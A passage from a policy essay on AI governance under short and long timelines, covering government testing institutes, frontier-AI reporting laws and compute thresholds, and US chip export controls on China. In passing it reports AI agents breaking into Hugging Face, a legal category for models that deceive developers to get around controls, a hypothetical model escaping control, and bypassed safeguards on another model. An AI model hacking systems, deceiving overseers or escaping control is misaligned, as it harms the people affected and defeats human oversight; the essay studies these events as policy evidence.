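The voluntary agreements do not oblige companies to fix the flaws that testers find. Companies often try to fix them anyway, and British testers say that firms report back on their repairs. Companies have good reasons to cooperate, since outside experts find flaws for them at public expense. But most of the evidence comes from companies that were willing to be tested, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a company badly wanted to release a dangerous model, or intended to use one only internally.

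### How much of this another government could repeat

A mature institute takes years to build, as Winter and Bullock argue, but the British record suggests that a government can get useful information much sooner. If a government began in January 2027 and matched Britain's pace, it would run its first test around November 2027, in time for transformative AI in 2029. If it waited for a legal right to test and took as long as the EU, it would have that right in July 2029. People with short timelines therefore have a good reason to start voluntary testing while seeking legal powers.

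Other countries may find it hard to match Britain's pace, however. Sunak approached the companies when there were few frontier developers and no other government had such a deal. A country that starts in 2027 would have to compete with Britain and richer companies for the same small group of experts. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to only one foreign government suggests that a new institute could hire good people and still have nothing important to test. Smaller countries might do better to pay for joint work with the British than to build their own teams.

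On long timelines, it matters more whether an institute can keep its staff and its independence. An American institute that has to be useful in 2040 must get through the presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. CAISI lost its original name and much of its mission within two years of its founding, after a single presidential election. The CAISI bill in the House would establish it in law, making it harder for a president to abolish. But Congress would still set its budget each year, and the White House could still ignore its findings.

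## Reporting rules and the compute thresholds that trigger them

The British and American testing institutes mainly see what AI companies agree to show them. A disclosure law gives officials some information even if a company doesn't want to share it, and costs far less than a large staff of experts. But the law has to specify which companies it covers, and most such laws do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. These thresholds can become outdated within a few years.

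### Publishing, reporting, registering and auditing

A *transparency duty* requires a company to publish information, such as how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. Academics, journalists and competitors can then look for mistakes that a small agency would miss. Legislators can also see from published safety policies what the more careful companies already do, and later require it of every company. But publishing everything would give away trade secrets or help attackers.

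A *reporting duty* requires a company to give information to a government agency, usually in confidence. It suits sensitive matters such as security measures and accidents. After collecting accident reports for several years, an agency can write rules based on failures that have happened. Officials who learn of a danger quickly can also use any emergency powers they have.

*Registration* puts a company on an official list before it builds or operates a model. The list alone prevents little, but it makes licensing easier to introduce later because officials already know which companies would need a licence.

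In an *audit*, an independent expert checks whether a company's statements are true. If a government later wants to require models to pass an inspection before release, it will need experienced auditors and agreed methods, and regular audits help develop both.

Winter and Bullock think American states should focus on transparency and leave reporting to the federal government, because states generally lack the capacity to handle sensitive information securely. States have taken on both because the federal attempt failed.

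### The rules compared

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department, building on President Biden's executive order, proposed that frontier developers report regularly. It abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains how New York amended its act in March 2026 to resemble California's. The state entries below follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

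| | Commerce proposal | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP or own very large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP |
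| What they disclose | Training plans, security measures and safety test results, to the department | Safety framework and model reports, to the public; serious incidents and risks from internal use, to the state | Same as California, plus registration | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| Deadlines | Every quarter, with 30 days to answer follow-up questions | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; internal risks usually every quarter | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; internal risks usually every quarter | Model reports before release; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
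| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies already did. Companies must publish a model report, but they can do so by including the information in the "system card" that many developers already release. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the state can now sue them for breaking commitments that used to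 be voluntary.

Both state laws reserve these fines for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid a serious incident would break the law without risking these fines. Even for large developers the fines are low, since a million dollars is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

New York's registration rule is also weaker than it first appears. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. The state requires registered developers to pay the running costs of the office that oversees them. This may be the more useful innovation, since it could spare the office some of the budget problems that have limited CAISI.

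Neither state requires independent audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, and the auditor would have sent the state a summary, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. On short timelines, audits that began in 2030 might have come too late.

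### What the first year of filings has shown

Very little of what companies have told California is public. They submit incident reports and risk summaries through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as confidential, and the law exempts these documents from public records requests. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the state does not have to publish anonymised figures until January 2027.

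When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, in the year's best-known incident, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth comes closer to covering the attack because it applies to a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

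In 2025, legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. That saved companies from reporting trivial events but removed much of the value of early warnings. New York's act uses the same four categories, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped in July. However, the act lets the state's regulator add reporting requirements, which could close the gap without a new law.

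The break-in led to calls for a stronger law, including from OpenAI, the company responsible. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted the state to strengthen SB 53.

Published reports have been more useful than confidential filings so far, because outsiders can use them to compare a company's promises with its conduct. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, described this as a possible breach of SB 53. By early December California had not announced any penalties under the law.

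The state used other powers to respond to the break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If that is true, even a subpoena can produce little information when the company decides what to send.

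The EU's AI Office has demanded more documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents but has not fined either company. Its powers are much stronger than California's, so its next steps will be a better test of whether reporting leads to action.

### How quickly a threshold loses accuracy

Compute thresholds are practical because developers can estimate before training whether a model will exceed one, and officials can apply them without elaborate tests. Their weakness is that better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

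Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A model that originally needed *k* times the threshold can then be matched from below the threshold after

t = ln *k* / ln *r* years.

Scher and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations both use a rate at which the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of about three each year. For a model trained with ten times the threshold, the compute needed falls to the threshold after t = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If a company trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in January 2027, another developer could match it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP by about February 2029, and neither state law would cover the second model.

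Training efficiency may now be improving faster. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, the compute needed to train the same model would fall ninefold a year and drop below the threshold after about one year. METR's estimate covers AI progress at a single company, so this is a plausible fast case rather than a measurement of efficiency across the industry.

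A fixed threshold also stops identifying the leading models. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, a model at the frontier today will have a tenth of the leaders' compute in about a year and a half. A legislature should therefore keep raising the threshold if it wants to cover only the leaders, but keep lowering it if it wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. California's legislature chose to cover the leaders in SB 53, but acknowledged in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier may someday pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

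### Thinking longer and learning from other models

Training compute excludes *inference-time compute*, the computing power a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. If the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, and extra reasoning also let a developer use a third as much, a model at that level would fall below the threshold a year earlier.

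Counting inference toward the threshold would not solve this, because a single task uses far less compute than training. Britain's AI Security Institute let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt to take over its simulated network. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but a model that used 100 billion weights for each token would need roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁹ for an attempt that used all 100 million tokens. It could make five million such attempts before reaching 10²⁶ operations.

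*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", creates a different gap. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without repeating its training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models trained on the answers of its R1 model. The California and New York definitions count later fine-tuning of a model, but neither mentions the compute that went into a separate teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, but the amended act has no such clause.

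### California's 100-million-dollar line

SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock use it as an example of how quickly thresholds can become outdated. The $100 million threshold seemed sensible when the legislature passed the bill, but DeepSeek then apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1.

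Critics of that comparison point out that a final training run costs much less than developing a model. DeepSeek's figure covered about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each and excluded earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the purchase of the chips. The critics are right about DeepSeek's resources, and a rival could not build a frontier model from scratch for $6 million. Their objection is weaker as a defense of SB 1047, because the bill also counted only the cost of the compute used in training.

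Changing the bill's $100 million cost threshold alone would not have brought R1 under the bill, because R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 25 times less than the compute threshold. The case is better evidence that two outdated tests can miss the same model, and that a law that measures only one training run can make a developer with large resources look small.

### Three ways to update a threshold

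The simplest remedy is to let an agency change the definition. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. An early draft of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power, but legislators replaced it with an annual recommendation from the Department of Technology. The first recommendation is due by January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt it. SB 53 took almost a year from introduction to entry into force. At that pace, a new threshold would apply in January 2028. By then, the compute needed for a fixed capability might have fallen by another factor of three.

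The department's reviews may cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The more serious drawback of letting an agency decide is that unelected officials could extend a law to companies that legislators never meant to cover. Winter and Bullock note that legislators probably added SB 1047's cost threshold to reassure start-ups, so smaller companies may fear the flexibility that regulators want.

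A *company-based test* applies duties according to a developer's revenue, research spending or role in the industry. It avoids disputes over when a modified model counts as a new one, which have caused uncertainty under the AI Act. It can cover a company's security and internal use of models as well as individual releases. But revenue is a poor measure because a well-funded developer may have nothing to sell yet. Industry groups opposed SB 53's revenue test for this reason, citing an expert group that Newsom had convened. The experts warned that such tests could miss small developers of risky models while including huge companies that were only experimenting with AI. Research spending would catch more of the well-funded start-ups, though companies could dispute which costs count.

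*Capability triggers* apply a duty when a model shows a specified ability, such as taking over a simulated corporate network. They come closest to measuring the danger, but someone has to run the tests, and the developer cannot know the result before training. Tests also become outdated, as Britain's expert cyber challenges did within about a year, and a model might perform below its real ability. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. This is a good argument against relying on capability alone.

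These remedies work best together. A low compute threshold could identify models worth checking at little expense, a spending test could add well-funded companies, and capability tests could reserve the most demanding duties for models that prove dangerous. This would be more complicated than a single threshold, and a company near the edge of several tests might need lawyers to work out which duties applied. That complexity seems reasonable when the duties are strict, but excessive when a company only has to send an occasional email.

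### Whether reporting pays on both timelines

Collecting information costs little. The Commerce proposal would have required very little from about five companies, and legislative analysts expected California's emergency office to spend perhaps a few million dollars a year on the work. California's industry groups had a stronger objection about security, because a state office that holds companies' risk assessments becomes a target for spies. Officials can reduce that danger by collecting less, but the most sensitive reports are often the most useful.

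If transformative AI arrives in 2029, SB 53 has the advantage that its duties are already in force and officials are learning to use them. If it arrives in 2040, regulators could have more than a decade of incident records to draw on. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's main purpose as collecting evidence now so that legislators can write better rules later. They also think California needs better information about serious incidents and more capacity to assess models.

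The thresholds would be useless by 2040 if nobody revised them. If the compute needed for a fixed capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in thirteen years. The trend may well slow before then, but even a much slower decline would leave the current thresholds far out of date.

Federal opposition may end the state laws sooner. In an executive order, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. Both states' laws let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but the federal government would have to create one first.

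Some critics object that information is of little use to a government that cannot act on it. Suppose a company told California in a quarterly summary that a model it was using internally might escape its control. The state could question the company or sue it under other laws, but SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend the model. SB 53 also does not clearly permit officials to warn the federal government, because its provision on sharing reports with other authorities covers incidents and employees' complaints but does not mention these summaries. New York's act expressly allows its office to share them.

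Information can make existing powers more useful, so the objection is too broad. A warning about software flaws helps other organisations protect themselves, and a false safety claim can support a lawsuit. Federal officials used export controls against Fable 5 within days of learning that researchers had bypassed its safeguards. A government may still be unable to stop a dangerous model, but each of these responses depends on someone finding out about the danger.

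The critics are right about emergencies. On a long timeline, a legislature can collect reports for several years before deciding which powers officials need, but on a short one, the first alarming report may arrive too late to pass a law. A government that takes a 2029 timeline seriously should therefore collect reports and, at the same time, seek a narrow power like the FRONTIER Act's to suspend dangerous models.

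## How much chip export controls are worth under each timeline

Reporting rules in California or Brussels have little effect on a company that builds and uses its models only in China. The United States has tried to slow such companies by limiting the computing power they can get, mainly through export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. The value of these controls depends heavily on timelines, because they may give the United States a lead for some years but also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually end that lead.

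### What the controls cover

The best-known controls apply to finished AI chips, such as Nvidia's. Others apply to *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the stacks of memory that sit beside a processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.

A third group of controls covers chip-making machines, especially those that use light to print circuits on silicon. *Extreme ultraviolet* (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print the finest patterns. Older *deep ultraviolet* (DUV) machines can produce fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times, but this *multi-patterning* is slower and ruins more chips.

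The rules of October 2022 limited both a chip's speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800, with slower connections, for Chinese customers. In October 2023 the Commerce Department began to rely mainly on computing performance, which restricted the H800 too. DeepSeek later found a way around the slow connections of the H800s it had obtained legally. According to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication between chips. The workaround also took the time of some very good engineers.

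Another set of rules in December 2024 widened the controls on chip-making equipment. The *foreign direct product rule* also lets American officials restrict some sales by foreign companies, because it covers items made abroad with US technology.

An export rule can bind companies the day it appears, but it takes longer to affect AI. In a 2025 online debate, a specialist in chip exports estimated that companies need 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then 6 to 18 months to train a model on them. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to affect AI because a factory has to install the machines and start production before anyone can buy the chips.

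| Control | Delay before it affects AI | First effect if it began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | One to two years for new models, less for running existing ones | 2028 or early 2029 |
| Memory and chip-design software | Probably between chips and machines | Around 2030 |
| Chip-making machines | About five years | Around 2032 |

Some historical evidence supports the estimate for machines. ASML has been unable to sell EUV machines to China since 2019, and the specialist thought this was visibly limiting SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, by 2023.

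### Too late or beside the point

The specialist was replying to a sceptic who argued that chip policy was too late on short timelines and irrelevant on long ones. A new chip factory takes years to build, so decisions made in 2025 could hardly change where chips were made by 2028. If AI spread gradually instead, countries would benefit mainly by using it, and chips would tend to go wherever they earned the most money.

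The sceptic added that China could make up for worse chips with cheaper electricity. If a chip uses four times as much electricity to do the same work, powering that work costs the same when electricity is a quarter of the price. But this leaves out the price of the chips, and cheap electricity does not help a company that can't get enough of them.

Defenders answered that the controls did not have to stop every chip. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China, it could run ten times as many AI agents even if both countries had equally good models. Renting chips abroad is also not a full substitute for owning them, because Washington can cut off access, Chinese privacy law makes it harder to process some data abroad, and a government can seize data centres on its territory during a conflict.

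These replies changed the sceptic's mind about export controls, though not about building factories. The sceptic accepted that controls on finished chips could affect Chinese models within two years, and that compute was much harder to rent than the original argument had assumed. But controls on machines still looked too late for people who expected transformative AI in 2029 or 2030. The sceptic came to think that export controls would probably matter, but that their overall value was very unclear.

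The sceptic also worried that, on the shortest timelines, fighting over hardware would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate to prevent a loss of control over AI. This is a serious drawback for anyone who agrees with MIRI that the two countries need to halt dangerous training together.

### A temporary lead or a stronger competitor

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for strict controls in January 2025. He thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and bring large military advantages, so he wanted democracies to be ahead by then. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

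The controls could matter even if Chinese companies copied the best American models. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom ICLE quotes, pointed out that training a model achieves little by itself. Large economic or military effects come from running it at scale, which takes many chips. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, supported this view when he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

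Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the restrictions would create competitors in an industry that American companies dominated. If major breakthroughs took ten years or more, China would have time to develop its own chips, and the controls would mainly reduce Nvidia's sales and speed up China's chip development. He would have dropped the controls on finished chips and strengthened those on chip-making machines. He also worried that if Chinese companies could not buy from TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, China would have less to lose from a war that destroyed TSMC's factories.

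A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that without controls China would have half as much AI compute as the United States, and that controls cut this to a tenth but spur China to build its own supply, so the ratio then grows by 20% a year. China would be back to half after

t = ln 5 / ln 1.2 ≈ 8.8 years.

If the controls took effect in January 2027, they would set China back until late 2035 and leave it stronger after that. They would help the United States if transformative AI arrived in 2029 and backfire if it arrived in 2040. If the ratio grew by 35% a year instead, the turning point would come in mid-2032.

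These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that China's position would stay the same without controls. If China would have built its own chip industry anyway, the turning point would come later or not at all. The disagreement between Amodei and Thompson therefore depends on how much of China's progress in chips is a response to American policy, as well as on AI timelines.

### The H200 decision and the plateau that did not last

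In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and said the United States was handing away its advantage.

Two months later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended the decision. It argued that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been only a few years away and achievable only with the best American chips, but that scaling up models had "hit a wall" and further progress would come from useful applications. In that case, strict controls would shut US companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies. Sullivan and Tal Feldman had also written in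 January that the right policy depended largely on whether AI was accelerating or reaching a plateau, but they drew the opposite conclusion for a world in which it accelerated.

The commentary relied on slow technical progress, but the plateau, if it ever existed, did not last. Anthropic announced Mythos less than six weeks after the commentary appeared. By November 2026, METR's time horizons were growing fast and AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is imminent, and someone could still defend looser controls by arguing that AI will take decades to spread.

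Its other argument has held up better. Brookings noted that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a good coding model, GLM-5, using only Chinese chips. This showed that export controls could not keep China out of AI development altogether, but not that Chinese companies had enough chips to keep up with American ones at scale.

The H200 licences also had conditions. Nvidia could sell no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, buyers had to pass checks meant to prevent military use, and the US government took 25% of the price. Officials had the chips sent through the United States first so they could collect this money as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

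Officials differed over how carefully to review the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed staff to approve them faster. By mid-July more Chinese buyers had licences, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as still negligible.

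Beijing also restricted H200 imports, and began to admit the chips case by case only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Sales then grew quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them.

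Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". But the H200 episode suggests that the United States could no longer keep that market just by permitting sales, because the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Ben Thompson could reply that Beijing had learned from the earlier controls not to depend on American chips. If so, loosening them now would not undo the damage.

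### What Chinese companies can make

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the American export controls of 2022. SMEE, a Shanghai company that makes lithography machines, was founded in 2002. The government set up a large national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set ambitious targets for replacing imports.

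That wish has been much harder to fulfil for machines than for chips. In its first 23 years, SMEE gained almost no market share and did not produce an immersion DUV machine, the most advanced kind below EUV. SMIC relies on ASML's machines. ICLE cites an estimate that SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made without EUV machines by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. One of these chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, when TSMC was already making more advanced 3-nanometre chips.

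SMIC has struggled more with quantity. Factories cut chips from silicon discs called wafers, and SMIC had planned to process hundreds of thousands of them a month at 7 nanometres, but the controls held it to the low tens of thousands. Experts disagree about how small a process it can reach without EUV. Ben Thompson thought it reasonable to assume that SMIC would get no further than 7 nanometres, while the specialist in the 2025 debate thought multi-patterning might reach about 2 nanometres or slightly below, at greater cost and with more waste.

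Memory may currently be a tighter limit than lithography. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months but admitted that it could not meet demand. In early December, Huawei asked prospective customers for another version, the 960DT, to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which suggests that it does not have enough. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) adds that Huawei's researchers will present a custom memory design in February 2027, with a data connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the latest standard. However, a design presented at a conference is still far from mass production.

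Chinese chipmakers look stronger when judged by market share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon would dominate sales of chips for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives one forecast of how large the domestic share could become. But that share can rise without much growth in production. If China's total supply fell by half while the domestic share rose from 40% to 90%, Chinese companies would be making only an eighth more chips.

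In the argument between Amodei and Thompson, Huawei's shortages also make the claim that restricting American chips strengthens China look weaker, for now, than it did in 2025. If Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, additional customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will do little to speed its progress, because it needs machines and memory more than demand. The controls probably did help Huawei earlier by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers' money and software will keep helping it.

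On long timelines, export controls could be worth less because China could catch up in chip production. SEMI, the industry's trade association, forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chip-making equipment in 2025, more than half the roughly $70 billion expected for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. A sceptic of the controls in a 2025 debate thought Chinese investment would overwhelm Western production after 2035. One defender of the controls also thought China could largely catch up by then, but thought it much less likely before then.

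Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed its comparable o1 model. Later estimates of how long China would need to catch up if American companies paused ranged from 6 to 14 months. Chinese developers can learn from published research, distil other companies' models, and train on chips that they rent abroad or bought before the rules tightened. China can therefore have models nearly as good as American ones but be able to run far fewer copies of them.

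### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The high end would be a serious breach of the controls, but 10,000 chips would hardly matter in an industry whose largest buyers order hundreds of thousands.

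A scandal at Nvidia brought chip export controls before the Senate on 3 December 2026. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in November but had since returned, told the Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Senator Elizabeth Warren also blamed the government, asking why "our government let him do that", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

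Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the Commerce Department blocked sales in October 2023 to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly formed Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which suppliers could sell to it without a licence because, on paper, it was not Chinese.

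Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that the US government had already put on a trade blacklist. Nvidia could supply Aivres without a licence because the export controls did not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

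McGuire thinks Huang did not answer the most important question at the hearing, which was how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. Without that number, officials cannot tell whether the controls were failing or mostly working with some leaks. The case suggests that how long a chip control stays useful depends on enforcement as well as on Chinese technology. A control can lose much of its value within weeks if a buyer can avoid it by registering a company in Singapore.

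### New rules in November and a bill in December

The US government has changed its chip export policy several times in two years. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the Biden-era diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for model weights. The administration allowed H200 sales that December and tightened the controls again in November 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the newest rule, which took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the licence category for model weights.

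The rule's largest change is that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that rents "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The licence requirement weakens the argument that it doesn't matter where chips are because companies can rent them.

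The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to "super intelligence" chips. The label may be little more than branding, but it contrasts sharply with the plateau that supporters of looser controls described in February.

Congress may soon put some of the controls into law. In July legislators moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on the day of Huang's testimony (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half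 a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The AI safety bills of 2026 were not attached to a bill that passes so reliably.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law at the end of December 2026, the ban could end in mid-2028. A president could maintain the controls after that under existing law, but the act would not guarantee them in 2029, when people with short timelines might need them most.

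**The MATCH Act** would ban exports of all ASML immersion DUV machines to China. SMIC already owns some, so the ban would restrict new factories before it affected existing ones. Given the delays estimated above, it would start to affect AI in about 2032. The ban also depends on the Netherlands' cooperation, and ASML has strong reasons to resist because China accounted for 29% of its sales in 2023.

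The Chip Security Act is meant to make smuggling easier to detect. The Commerce Department would require a way to check whether each exported chip had been diverted, such as inspections or location checks. For a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

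In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, finds two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. Inspections could be "periodic" rather than random, which would give companies time to move incriminating items before an inspector came. The bill's deadlines are also long, some longer than Rehman's own AI timelines. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require safeguards on exported chips. If the bill became law in December 2026, chips exported from the end of 2027 would carry them. That might be soon enough for a 2029 timeline, but millions of older chips would still lack the safeguards.

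### Which controls keep their value longest

Controls on chipmaking machines will probably stay effective longest, because China has made the least progress in replacing those machines. The specialist in the 2025 debate expected China to lack EUV machines for at least five more years, and perhaps well into the 2030s. Ben Thompson, who opposed the controls on chips, wanted stricter controls on machines. A government that is unsure about timelines therefore has good reason to keep the existing machine controls, though new ones would do little before the early 2030s.

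Controls on selling and renting out finished chips are more useful if transformative AI arrives in 2029, because they take effect soonest. They are also easier to evade and, as happened with the H200, easier for a president to relax. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, these controls may have cost American companies more than a decade of sales to China for a lead that ended years earlier. Even so, dropping them now would probably not win back those sales while Beijing restricts imports.

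| Control | If AI arrives in 2029 | If AI arrives in 2040 | Evidence that it has lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and renting | Most useful, if enforced | Probably obsolete | Chinese companies turn down American chips that both governments would let them buy |
| Memory | Useful, since shortages are already limiting Huawei | Probably obsolete | Huawei sells AI chips in large numbers with Chinese memory |
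| Machines | Existing controls help, new ones come too late | Uncertain | SMIC makes advanced chips in large numbers on Chinese lithography machines |

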